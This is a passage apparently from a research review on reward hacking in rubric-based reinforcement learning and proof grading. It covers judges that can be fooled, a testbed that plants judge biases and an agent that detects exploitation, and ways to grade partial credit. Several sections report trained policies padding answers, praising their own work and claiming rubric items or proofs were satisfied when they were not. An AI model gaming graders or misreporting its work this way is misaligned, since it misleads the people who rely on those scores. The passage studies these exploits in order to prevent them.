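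Almost every figure comes from a single run. The exception is the 4B medical model, which the researchers trained twice with half the items dropped. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The science gains of 5 to 7 points are larger than this 3.1-point difference, but most of the other gains aren't.

Rubrics also contain redundant items, which weakens dropout. Four items in the foot rubric reward the same point about gravity, and if each is dropped with probability one half, all four are dropped together in only one of every 16 steps on average. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similarly worded items as a block. This raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons. However, the largest gain comes from the later of two pairs of 4B medical runs, and in the earlier pair ordinary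 dropout did better by 1.1 points.

This is evidence about judge error more than about padding, because the four measures the researchers tracked were all rubric scores or differences between the two judges' marks. One sign of padding was that, late in training without dropout, every answer from the 8B science policy ran to the length limit, and much of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. The policies trained with dropout kept more varied wording.

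### Rule checks and hidden targets

Another way to reduce judge error is to give the judge less to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper, trains models to answer questions about images. Its rubrics have only about three items each, and about three fifths of the items concern something a program can check, such as a number, a time or a position in the image.

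For these items, a language model only copies out the value that the answer gives, and a program compares it with the target. The model isn't given the target, because it might copy that instead. It also isn't given the image, either for these items or for the remaining ones, which it judges itself, because it might work out the correct answer from the image and give credit for something the policy never wrote.

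In one example, the question is which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The answer discusses combustion and a "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never names the boiler. An ordinary judge gave it full credit, but the extractor found no value to copy, so the program gave it zero.

Yu and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, the latter split evenly among four kinds. The table shows how often the judge gave undeserved credit.

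| Version of the judge | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Nothing hidden, targets included | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No rule checks | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so, as with the exam scorers of 2020, this measure didn't reveal the difference between them. The improvements are modest. On answers written to fool the judge, the rule-checked items had a higher error rate than the judged ones (21.4% against 13.7%). Although persuasive wording doesn't affect a program, the extractor can still pass it a value that the answer never properly gave.

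The third change concerns items with a graded score, such as how closely a transcription matches the original. If most answers score above 0.9, ten mistakes cost hardly more than one. Before adding up the items, Yu and colleagues stretch each item's scores within the group:

$$\tilde s_i=\ell+(u-\ell)\,\frac{s_i-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

The range from $\ell$ to $u$ is 0.5 to 1 if every score is above a threshold, 0 to 0.5 if every score is below it, and 0 to 1 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.78 and 1. Stretching doesn't change the score of an item that the judge marks only as met or not met, so it would not reduce padding under the medical rubrics.

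A further rule would stop additional items from compensating for a missing essential one, as they did for the bicarbonate answer with the wrong dose. If an answer fails one essential item, or meets two only partly, its whole reward is zero. The rule can be harsh when combined with stretching, because only the best score in the group becomes 1, so an answer that comes a close second on two graded essential items gets zero.

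Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on each of three datasets, once with this reward and once with binary grading. The model's average score over 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training. It rose to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the new reward, and to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with binary grading. They chose the best checkpoint of each run using the same benchmarks, which inflates the scores for both rewards. Their ablations cover the judge but not the stretching or the rule for essential items, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the new reward's advantage of 0.8 to 1.7 points.

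### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training it is hard to tell which of a judge's weaknesses a policy has found. The testbed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, called CHERRL, avoids this by adding a known one to the reward:

$$R=J+\alpha b$$

$J$ is an ordinary judge's rubric score, $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The four planted features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise and a rigid layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one feature at a time on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. They marked the start of hacking as the step by which the total reward had diverged from $J$ and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

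| Dataset | Planted preference | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Layout | Not exploited | – |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | Not exploited | – |

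The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each dataset, the exploit started earlier when the ratio was higher, probably because training reinforces a harmless habit along with the good answers that contain it. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that the first exploits will look like ordinary good style.

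Once a policy had found a preference, its use of the preferred feature usually spread fast. In the HealthBench run where the preference was for particular words, the share of high-scoring answers using them rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The preferred layout on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Qwen3-4B could produce that layout only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so the layout may have spread slowly because it was harder to produce.

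The researchers also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics from a training log without being told the judge's bias. It compares early and late answers, guesses the shortcut and estimates when it began. The best version detected all six cases. Four of its estimated starts fell within the plausible range, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps early. Simpler monitors that checked fixed samples missed three cases.

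The detector was less good at naming the exploit. On HealthBench, it cited the right phrase as evidence but labelled the word preference as length inflation. The evaluation also left out the two runs without hacking, so the detector's false alarm rate is unknown. A bonus worth half the maximum rubric score is also much cruder than a real judge's biases, which may be harder to spot.

### Items against self-praise

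Self-praise took longest to appear in CHERRL but did the most damage. It lowered the policy's HealthBench score to 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the policy trained without a planted bias.

Policies also learn this exploit on their own. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly wrote that it had satisfied the rubric when the required derivation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers in 41.2% of the groups earned full marks, so the rubric could no longer rank the answers within those groups.

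For *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on thousands of rubrics for open-ended tasks and included items aimed at self-praise. Such items compensate for judge error, since a careful judge would give self-praise no credit. CHERRL shows that the problem is worth preventing, but its researchers didn't test whether such an item would prevent it. A developer who wrote these items after a 400-step pilot run could also have missed the self-praise.

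A more general defence is to make the judge point to its evidence. *MetaRubric* found that when the content an item required was deleted, GPT-4o-mini still awarded the item 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. Its judge therefore scores each item separately on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it, and counts only the lowest score. Removing these checks lowered results by 1.22 points on HealthBench Hard and 2.59 on a benchmark of dental X-rays, in single runs.

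### Penalties and grouped items

None of these changes to the judge penalizes irrelevant text. An absence item does, provided that the judge can mark it reliably. Li and colleagues got a lower HealthBench score with penalty items, which suggests that reliable marking is difficult.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combines penalties with grouping. A language model sorts the rubric items into two to five phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a phase's points only if it meets every item in that phase and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. Before training, the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to sample answers. This raised the ordinary sum of points by 0.3 but lowered the new reward by 5.8.

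The trained 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.8 on the physicians' items, compared with 26.0 under the ordinary sum and 54.1 before training. Most of the recovery came from the grouping. Leaving out the named failures lowered the score only to 34.5, a difference within the spread between runs, and grouping the original items without rewording them gave 34.9. Changing the items' weights without grouping them gave 25.3, which was no improvement. So grouping addresses what the rubric omits about priorities, but it did not stop padding. Points still add up across phases, and the answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training.

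### Charging for length

A length penalty addresses omission without anyone having to foresee what the padding will contain. Its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the reward falls by $c$ for every character, and a sentence of $n$ characters has probability $p$ of meeting a missing item worth $w$ of the $W$ available points. Adding the sentence pays if

$$p\,\frac{w}{W}>c\,n$$

Under the lower of the two length penalties that developers apply to HealthBench scores, adding a 100-character sentence to try to match an 8-point item in the 228-point foot rubric raises the expected score if the chance of a match is above about 8%. Under the higher penalty, the chance must be above 22%. The penalty therefore discourages only the least likely guesses.

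Penalizing each guess directly works most naturally where the answer is a list. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name the emotions in a recording. The model learned to list many emotion words, since each was another chance to match the reference. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by a penalty based on the number of words in the answer and in the reference. For prose, the penalty would have to count claims instead. The TREC assessors found this unworkable by hand, but a language model might manage it.

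Evidence from medical training is discouraging so far, since halving the maximum length barely improved the score on the physicians' items. *MetaRubric* multiplies its reward by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of three ratings for relevance, coherence and concision, so padding can reduce an answer's reward by up to half. But every ablation kept this factor, so its effect is unknown.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

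A fixed penalty can only cover exploits that somebody anticipated. *CARE* (2026) instead updates the rubric as hacking appears. It either rewrites a flawed item, which mostly helps with judge error, or adds one for behaviour that no item covers, which mostly helps with omissions. DR Tulu, a research assistant that Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, keeps adding negative rules for exploits that appear in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing rubric defects before training starts, since methods like dropout leave them in place.

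Refining a rubric doesn't necessarily make it harder to exploit. *Chasing the Tail* recommends adding items that separate excellent answers from merely great ones, and reports that this substantially reduces over-optimization. RubricHub's third round had much the same aim, but the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on its rubrics still padded their answers.

*MetaRubric* has the most detailed test of revision during training. After each stage, a model may reword an unclear item, for instance from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The change is kept only if it improves agreement with stronger judges on other answers and preserves the original requirement. Weights also shift towards the kinds of item that the policy fails most often. By the end of training, the model had revised 45.2% of the HealthBench items. Freezing both wording and weights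 lowered the score on HealthBench Hard by 3.17 points.

Training a fresh policy on the final rubric worked much less well than revising the rubric during training. The fresh policy scored 9.04 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 13.02 for the policy trained while the rubric changed and 10.56 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. The researchers conclude that the sequence of revisions matters because each one addresses what the policy is getting wrong at the time. Each condition was run only once, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

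Because every revision must preserve the original requirement, this procedure can make a rubric item harder to exploit but can't add an item that penalizes irrelevant text. Negative rules can penalize it, but only after the policy has begun to exploit the gap and the exploit has been detected.

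## Marks for good steps under a wrong conclusion in mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof either establishes its statement or fails, but most failed proofs contain some correct steps, and a grader has to decide how many marks those steps deserve. Partial credit encourages attempts that collect marks for correct-looking steps without making progress toward a proof. Such attempts can be harder to spot than a wrong sum, because a problem that begins "Prove that" states the conclusion, so any attempt can end with the required sentence, whether or not the argument supports it.

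### Seven points for a proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) marks each proof from 0 to 7. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme on this scale for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to prove that a polynomial of degree $n$ has a root that isn't real, given that its roots are distinct, its constant term is nonzero and, for some $k < n$, every divisor of degree $k$ has at least one zero coefficient.

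The reference solution is a proof by contradiction that assumes all the roots are real. It first reduces the problem to $k=n-1$. Leaving out one linear factor at a time then gives $n$ polynomials, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, so only $n-2$ positions remain, and two of the polynomials must have a zero coefficient in the same position. Leaving out both of the factors missing from those two gives a polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row. A lemma completes the proof by showing that no such polynomial has only real, distinct roots.

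| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to $k=n-1$ | 1 |
| Show that two polynomials share a zero position | 2 |
| Deduce two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove the lemma | 2 (1 for a partial proof) |

The scheme also caps the total at 6 if the reduction lacks a justification, 5 if the proof of the lemma is flawed, and 3 if the argument stops once two polynomials share a zero position. Merely stating theorems or working through examples earns nothing.

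These caps mostly match what the points already add up to. The steps other than the reduction total 6, and the first two steps total 3. A cap has more effect when the pieces are disconnected. If a policy writes out the first two steps and then a textbook proof of the lemma, with nothing to connect them, the points add up to 5. The proof keeps all 5 unless the grader decides that the argument really stopped after the first two steps and caps it at 3.

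Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the official solutions. Its instructions reserved at least 4 points for the main idea and had graders mark only the best of several proofs, so that a policy can't combine points from different attempts. Two experts who reviewed early schemes still found many that gave credit for stating a lemma or formula without proving it, and they called this the most important problem to fix. They judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset to be reasonable.

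### Grading with and without a scheme

Ma and colleagues collected 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, along with a proof of each problem from each of three leading models of the time (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). Experts with national-olympiad or Putnam-level experience scored all 435 proofs. At least two experts independently marked 41% of the proofs, and they agreed to within a point on 87.5% of those.

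The researchers then had language models grade the same proofs with different amounts of help. The table gives the results for o3, the most accurate grader. A positive bias means its scores were too high on average.

| Help given to o3 | Average error | Bias | Within one point of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
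| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

Without a reference solution and marking scheme, o3 over-scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points by 1.7 on average. It scored proofs worth 5 to 7 points 0.8 lower without these documents than with them. An unaided grader therefore narrows the gap between weak and strong proofs by roughly 2.5 points out of 7, and training depends on that gap. On one Putnam problem, the unaided grader described a proof as "essentially correct" and gave it 7. With both documents, it identified that a central inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1. Sixteen of the 20 largest disagreements between the two versions of the grader involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors.

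When the grader was given a reference solution along with the marking scheme, the average score rose for all six models tested, and five of them became less accurate. Perhaps a grader that has just read the complete argument fills in steps that the proof leaves out. Huawei's researchers hid the target values from their judge out of a similar concern.

The experts and the models used the same schemes, which makes the models look more accurate than they otherwise would. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its average error rose from 0.96 to between 1.16 and 1.20. That was still lower than its error when it graded from the reference solution alone.

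Partial marks also helped to choose among proofs. For each of 29 problems from 2025, o3 wrote 16 proofs, and a grader picked the best. When o3 labelled each proof only as correct or incorrect, its choices earned an average of 2.48 from the experts. Taking the median of five partial-credit scores raised the average to 4.14, close to the 4.62 that choosing the best proof every time would have earned. Binary labels don't separate a proof worth 5 from one worth 7, or one worth 3 from one worth 0. However, o3 wrote all the proofs before any grading took place, so no policy could learn the grader's weaknesses.

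### Errors in both directions

The best grader scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. The overrated proofs tended to look complete. One, for a 2025 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad problem, contains several correct manipulations but relies on a false claim that a whole range of values meets the condition. Another includes the claim that a certain quantity is never negative, although there are direct counterexamples. The grader treated this error as a missing justification, but it invalidated the entire method.

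One underrated proof, for a Putnam problem, analyses several cases correctly but ends with a wrong final expression that contradicts its earlier reasoning. The grader deducted points for this error twice, first by withholding credit for several steps and then by applying an overall deduction. In a geometry problem, o3 set up a valid proof with coordinates but mislabelled a point. The grader treated every later statement about angles and lines as unproven, while the human experts gave the proof high partial credit.

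For both the false claim and the mislabelled point, the grader had to judge how much of the remaining argument depended on the error. It assumed too little dependence for the false claim and too much for the label. Making the grader stricter or more lenient overall would therefore correct one mistake and worsen the other.

### Strict and liberal marking of the same exam

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, compared two marking policies on 28 scripts from an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. The strict policy required explicit evidence and complete justification. The liberal policy also gave credit for valid ideas with imperfect notation or presentation, but it didn't allow the grader to infer reasoning that wasn't there. Six models marked all seven questions under both policies. The table shows how far, on average, their marks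 were from the human marks.

| Model | Error per question, strict | Liberal | Error in exam total, strict | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

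Every model's marks were closer to the human marks under the liberal policy than under the strict one. Sapkota and Murshed had added the liberal policy because preliminary results under the strict policy looked too harsh, so some improvement was to be expected. Even under the liberal policy, no model matched the human mark exactly on more than 22% of answers.

The liberal policy was no better for ranking the students. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exam totals correlated with the human totals at 0.58 under the strict policy and 0.34 under the liberal one. With 28 scripts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.26 to 0.78, so the drop may be due to chance. The correlations for ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed.

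GRPO only compares answers to the same problem, so a grader that is uniformly too harsh does no harm in training, though it would give a student the wrong mark. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, therefore chose a training grader by subtracting each problem's average from both the grading model's scores and the human ones before comparing them. They used 438 solutions to 22 competition problems. By this measure, a strict prompt had an average error of 1.21, against 1.43 for a flexible version of the same prompt.

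Their grader was a small open model, which may explain the preference for strictness. Ma and colleagues found that o3 was more accurate with flexible instructions (an error of 0.96 against 1.10), while Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate with strict ones (1.23 against 1.34). A flexible grader has to recognize when an unfamiliar argument can replace a listed step, and weaker models tend to give too much credit for such arguments.

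### Pay, cap or give zero

A grader can respond to a wrong conclusion by giving full marks for each correct step, by capping the total, or by giving zero. For example, a problem might ask for the sum of the positive integers below 100 divisible by 3 or 5, with 2 points for each of three intermediate totals (the sums of the multiples of 3, 5 and 15) and 4 for the correct answer, 2318. If solutions with a wrong answer are capped at 3 points, one with all three totals right gets 6 points under the first policy, 3 under the second and 0 under the third.

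| Answer | Pay for each step | Cap at 3 | Give zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Honest slip: adds 315, gets 2948 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Forgets the overlap, gets 2633 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Stops after finding 1683 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bogus derivation of 2318 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Giving marks for each step is fair to everyone who follows the reference solution's route but goes wrong along the way. It also reduces the incentive to bluff. A policy that has found all three totals gains only 4 points by stating 2318 without deriving it, compared with 7 under the cap and 10 if a wrong answer earns zero. But the policy can keep earning 6 points without ever learning to finish.

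The cap halves that income. It is unfair to the honest slip, which now scores no better than the attempt that forgot the overlap.

Giving zero for a wrong answer stops this exploit completely, because correct-looking steps no longer earn marks on their own. But it is unfair to near misses, which all score below a bogus derivation that reaches the right answer. A proof always ends with the right conclusion because the problem states it, so the rule works there only if the grader finds the flaw.

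What a policy learns depends on the other attempts in its group. Suppose it makes four attempts: the full solution, the honest slip, the one that omits the overlap, and a guess that scores zero. Their advantages under GRPO are as follows.

| Answer | Pay for each step | Cap at 3 | Give zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +1.39 | +1.63 | +1.73 |
| Honest slip | +0.28 | −0.27 | −0.58 |
| Forgets the overlap | −0.28 | −0.27 | −0.58 |
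| Guess | −1.39 | −1.09 | −0.58 |

When steps earn full credit, training reinforces the slip even though another attempt solved the problem. With the cap, training discourages the slip instead. If the attempt that stops after 1683 replaces the full solution, every attempt fails. The cap then gives the slip and the forgotten overlap +0.82 each, the unfinished attempt 0 and the guess −1.63, so the policy still learns from partial progress when no attempt solves the problem.

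More generally, let a share $p$ of the attempts earn full marks and a share $q$ earn a fraction $c$ of them, while the rest earn nothing. The group average is $p+qc$, so training reinforces the partial answers only if

$$p<c\,(1-q)$$

If half the attempts are partial answers worth 0.6, training reinforces those answers until 30% of attempts succeed. Capping partial credit at 0.3 lowers that threshold to 15%. But on problems the policy never solves, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards restores the signal to full strength, so the cap gives no protection against fake progress.

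*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports failures at two extremes of reward design when training models to explain access-control decisions. The models padded their explanations when extra reasons carried no penalty. Rewarding only the decision gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, because the decisions were already right.

In some recent grading prompts, the mark depends on why the proof failed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, suggests a cap of 5 out of 7 for proofs with contradictory claims, but lets an incomplete proof keep its points if its logic is sound. Under the prompt in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), steps that depend on a false or unjustified central claim earn nothing, while valid milestones that don't depend on it keep their points. For the sum, the wrong sign comes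 after the three totals, so the honest slip would keep all 6 points. This seems the fairest of these rules, but it relies on the same judgment that Ma and colleagues' best grader got wrong in both directions.

### Steps that match and steps that count

A step can match the reference solution and still deserve no credit because the reasoning behind it is wrong. In the sum, an answer might say that the multiples of 15 were left out, so their total, 315, must be added. This also leads to 2948, with the same three totals as the answer that made a sign error. But that answer had a correct plan, while this one misunderstands the overlap. A rubric item that requires only 315 gives both answers the mark, whereas one that requires 315 "as the amount counted twice" gives it only to the answer with the sign error.

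In the polynomial problem, the lemma is true and the scheme awards 2 points for proving it, but it doesn't help a proof that never finds two consecutive zero coefficients. A policy could learn which standard lemmas often appear in reference solutions and prove them in case they match, which would be a mathematical form of coverage padding. The prompt in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* rules out credit for correct work on a route that demonstrably can't reach the conclusion. This rule is harder to apply than it sounds because the grader has to know that the route can't succeed.

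It is simpler to give credit only for listed steps. Under the grading prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), partial progress earns 1 point only if the grading guidelines explicitly mention it, and other partial results generally earn nothing. This prevents a policy from earning points with true but useless statements, but it also penalizes people who take a different approach to the proof.

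For example, one can add the numbers in blocks of 15. The numbers that count in the first block are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15, which sum to 60, and the pattern repeats. This method gives 2318 without producing 1683, 950 or 315, so the writer earns only the 4 points for the answer, as does someone who lists all 46 numbers. A writer who forgets the last number, 99, and reports 2219 earns nothing, although the attempt is just as good as the one with the honest slip that earns 6. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, partial credit can therefore push a policy towards the reference solution's method even if another suits it better.

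Ma and colleagues' experts saw this bias in the generated schemes. On one olympiad problem, the generated schemes gave points for steps in the official solution, while the official scheme gave points for the strength of the bound proved, whatever the argument. Their instructions therefore asked for a separate list of steps for each legitimate approach, with the grader counting only the best-scoring list. This covers alternatives the scheme's writer can foresee.

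### Provers trained on their marks

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a prover on a much coarser scale, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal error or severe gap. Good steps in a failed proof earn nothing, so a policy gains little by accumulating them. The grader, called the verifier, also had no reference solution to compare proofs against.

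The verifier was itself trained by reinforcement learning, on proofs that experts had scored. Apart from a format check, its reward depended only on how close its score came to the experts', as with the Rubric Reward Model. This left a loophole, because a verifier that correctly gave a flawed proof 0 earned full reward even if the faults it listed didn't exist. Binary grading in mathematics has the same weakness.

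To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the faults the verifier listed were real and justified its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. The same checking model supplied both these quality ratings and part of the training reward, so the rise may overstate the improvement.

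The prover had a different fault. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. This resembles the policy in *OPD Before RL* that claimed to have satisfied its rubric. They responded by paying for honest self-assessment. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the prover's own score and $m$ the quality of the self-assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

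$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

With $m=1$, a worthless proof earns 0 if the prover rates it perfect and 0.24 if the prover rates it worthless. A proof worth 0.5 earns 0.50 if rated perfect and 0.62 if rated accurately. Suppose the prover assigns probability $p$ to its proof being fully correct and the remaining probability to its being worthless. Rating it perfect then earns $p$ on average, and rating it worthless earns $0.24+0.52p$, so claiming success gives the higher average reward only when $p$ is above one half. This scheme also gives failed proofs partial credit, but for recognizing the failure rather than for steps that resemble a solution.

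The finished model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition by generating and checking proofs over many rounds. Human experts assessed the final proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier used to train the model.

Qu and colleagues tested the olympiad scale more directly by training a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on competition problems, using 0-to-7 marking schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro. Like the polynomial scheme, these included points for intermediate steps, zero-credit items and caps. The model had already learned to imitate proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2.

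| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training on marks | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Training on marks hardly changed the score on IMO-ProofBench but added more than 11 points on ProofBench, the dataset of Ma and colleagues. Because the training used the same style of marking scheme as ProofBench, some of that gain could come from learning what earns marks under such schemes. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is harder to explain that way, because that benchmark checks only final answers.

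The researchers also had an experienced evaluator check for reward hacking by comparing a sample of the model's proofs with the scores Gemini 3 Pro gave them during testing. The evaluator found no clear evidence of it. Gemini's scores were occasionally a little high, but they differed substantially from the evaluator's judgment on only one problem, a geometry question from IMO 2025. The evaluator judged a long calculation in that proof incorrect because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues don't consider this deliberate reward hacking, because other models often tried similar calculations. The evaluator also found that the original model's proofs often contained circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, and attributed these to its earlier training on final answers.

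This is encouraging, but it comes from one evaluator and a small sample. The grader during training was GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model than Gemini, and a policy is most likely to exploit the grader it trained against. A better test would have experts re-mark proofs from successive stages of training and check whether GPT-OSS-20B increasingly overrated the failed ones.

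## Rewarding each step and the self-correction loop

Most rubric rewards, including the Rubric Reward Model of Yuan and colleagues, give a whole solution a single score. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie and colleagues measured how often such a score rewards a wrong step or penalizes a correct one, and then gave each step its own reward. Earlier attempts to reward individual steps had also led to exploits.

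### Correct steps in wrong answers

The researchers took 1,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B had written to mathematics problems and had a judge mark each step as correct or incorrect.

| Solutions | Number | Steps | Steps that get the wrong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all steps correct | 194 | 1,012 | None |
| Right answer, some steps wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 wrong steps rewarded |
| Wrong answer, all steps correct | 18 | 101 | 101 correct steps penalized |
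| Wrong answer, some steps wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,521 correct steps penalized |

Training that reinforces every right answer and discourages every wrong one mistakenly rewards 18.2% of the steps in right answers (350 of 1,928). It also penalizes 49.9% of the steps in wrong answers (1,622 of 3,252), even though those steps are correct.

That condition describes binary grading. Under a rubric reward, a wrong answer with several good steps can score above the group average, and training then reinforces all its steps, including the bad ones. Xie and colleagues cite the two percentages as evidence against whole-answer rubric rewards, but the true shares under those rewards could be higher or lower.

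The 49.9% probably also overstates the unfairness. The judge was told to assume all earlier steps were correct, so a step that follows validly from a mistake counts as correct. If a solution miscalculates the sum of the multiples of 3 as 1638 and then correctly adds 950, the addition passes, although it only carries the error forward.

### Checking that never ends

Whole-answer rubric rewards can also encourage a policy to keep checking its work. If a rubric gives points for visible checking, such as confirming a result by a second method, the policy can earn them by rewriting and re-verifying finished steps. Repeating a step also gives the policy another chance to meet a rubric item that the first attempt missed. When the score goes up, training reinforces all the text, including the repeated calculations.

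On one AIME 2025 problem about a rectangle inside two touching circles, the policy trained on whole-answer rubric scores wrote 30,922 characters with 34 revision phrases such as "Wait". It reached the length limit without giving an answer. The policy trained on step-wise rewards solved the problem in 6,640 characters.

Xie and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems to see how common this was. They counted an answer as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, started "Step 1" more than once, repeated other step headings, or was more than 10% duplicate paragraphs.

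| Model | Looping answers | Self-correction phrases per answer | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% | 16.1% |
| Whole-answer rubric reward | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| Step-wise rubric reward | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% | 52.8% |

By this measure the untrained model looped most, so the loop rates don't support the claim that whole-answer rubric rewards cause looping. But the untrained model must have looped differently. Its answers averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases, so at most about 4% of them can have contained more than 20. Nearly all its looping answers therefore repeated headings or paragraphs. They were right more often than its other answers, which is unexpected if this repetition is a failure.

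The self-correction phrases are better evidence of the exploit. Compared with the untrained model, they were 28 times as common under the whole-answer reward and 16 times as common under the step-wise reward. The step-wise reward roughly halved the loop rate and limited the rise in self-correction, but did not prevent it.

It is less clear that the rubrics were responsible. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on final answers, and the researchers describe looping as a common failure of models trained that way. With a 32-billion-parameter model, both rubric-trained policies did write longer answers than one trained on final answers, which suggests the rubrics contributed. However, neither of the two example rubrics in the paper has an item for checking, and the instructions for writing rubrics specified only mathematical content. The rubrics plausibly gave the models an incentive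 to re-verify, but nobody has isolated its effect.

### One item, one step

To make the rubrics, GPT-5 wrote several solutions to each of 16,560 problems. It then compared those that reached the right answer with those that didn't, and wrote an average of 7.5 items per problem. Apart from a check of the final answer, each item is a suggested step, a pitfall or a bonus.

One problem gives $x+1/y=3$ and $y+1/x=4$ and asks for $xy+1/(xy)$. The suggested steps are to multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to $xy+2+1/(xy)$, and subtract 2 to get 10. The pitfall is forgetting the 2. The bonus is for finding the value without solving for $x$ and $y$, so anyone who follows the suggested steps also earns it.

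During training, the policy writes its solution in numbered steps. A judge, GPT-OSS-20B, decides whether the solution meets each item and names the step that the item concerns. Each type of item has a fixed budget of points, $R_\tau$, which its $N_\tau$ items share equally. An item that applies is therefore worth

$$\delta_j=\frac{R_\tau}{N_\tau}$$

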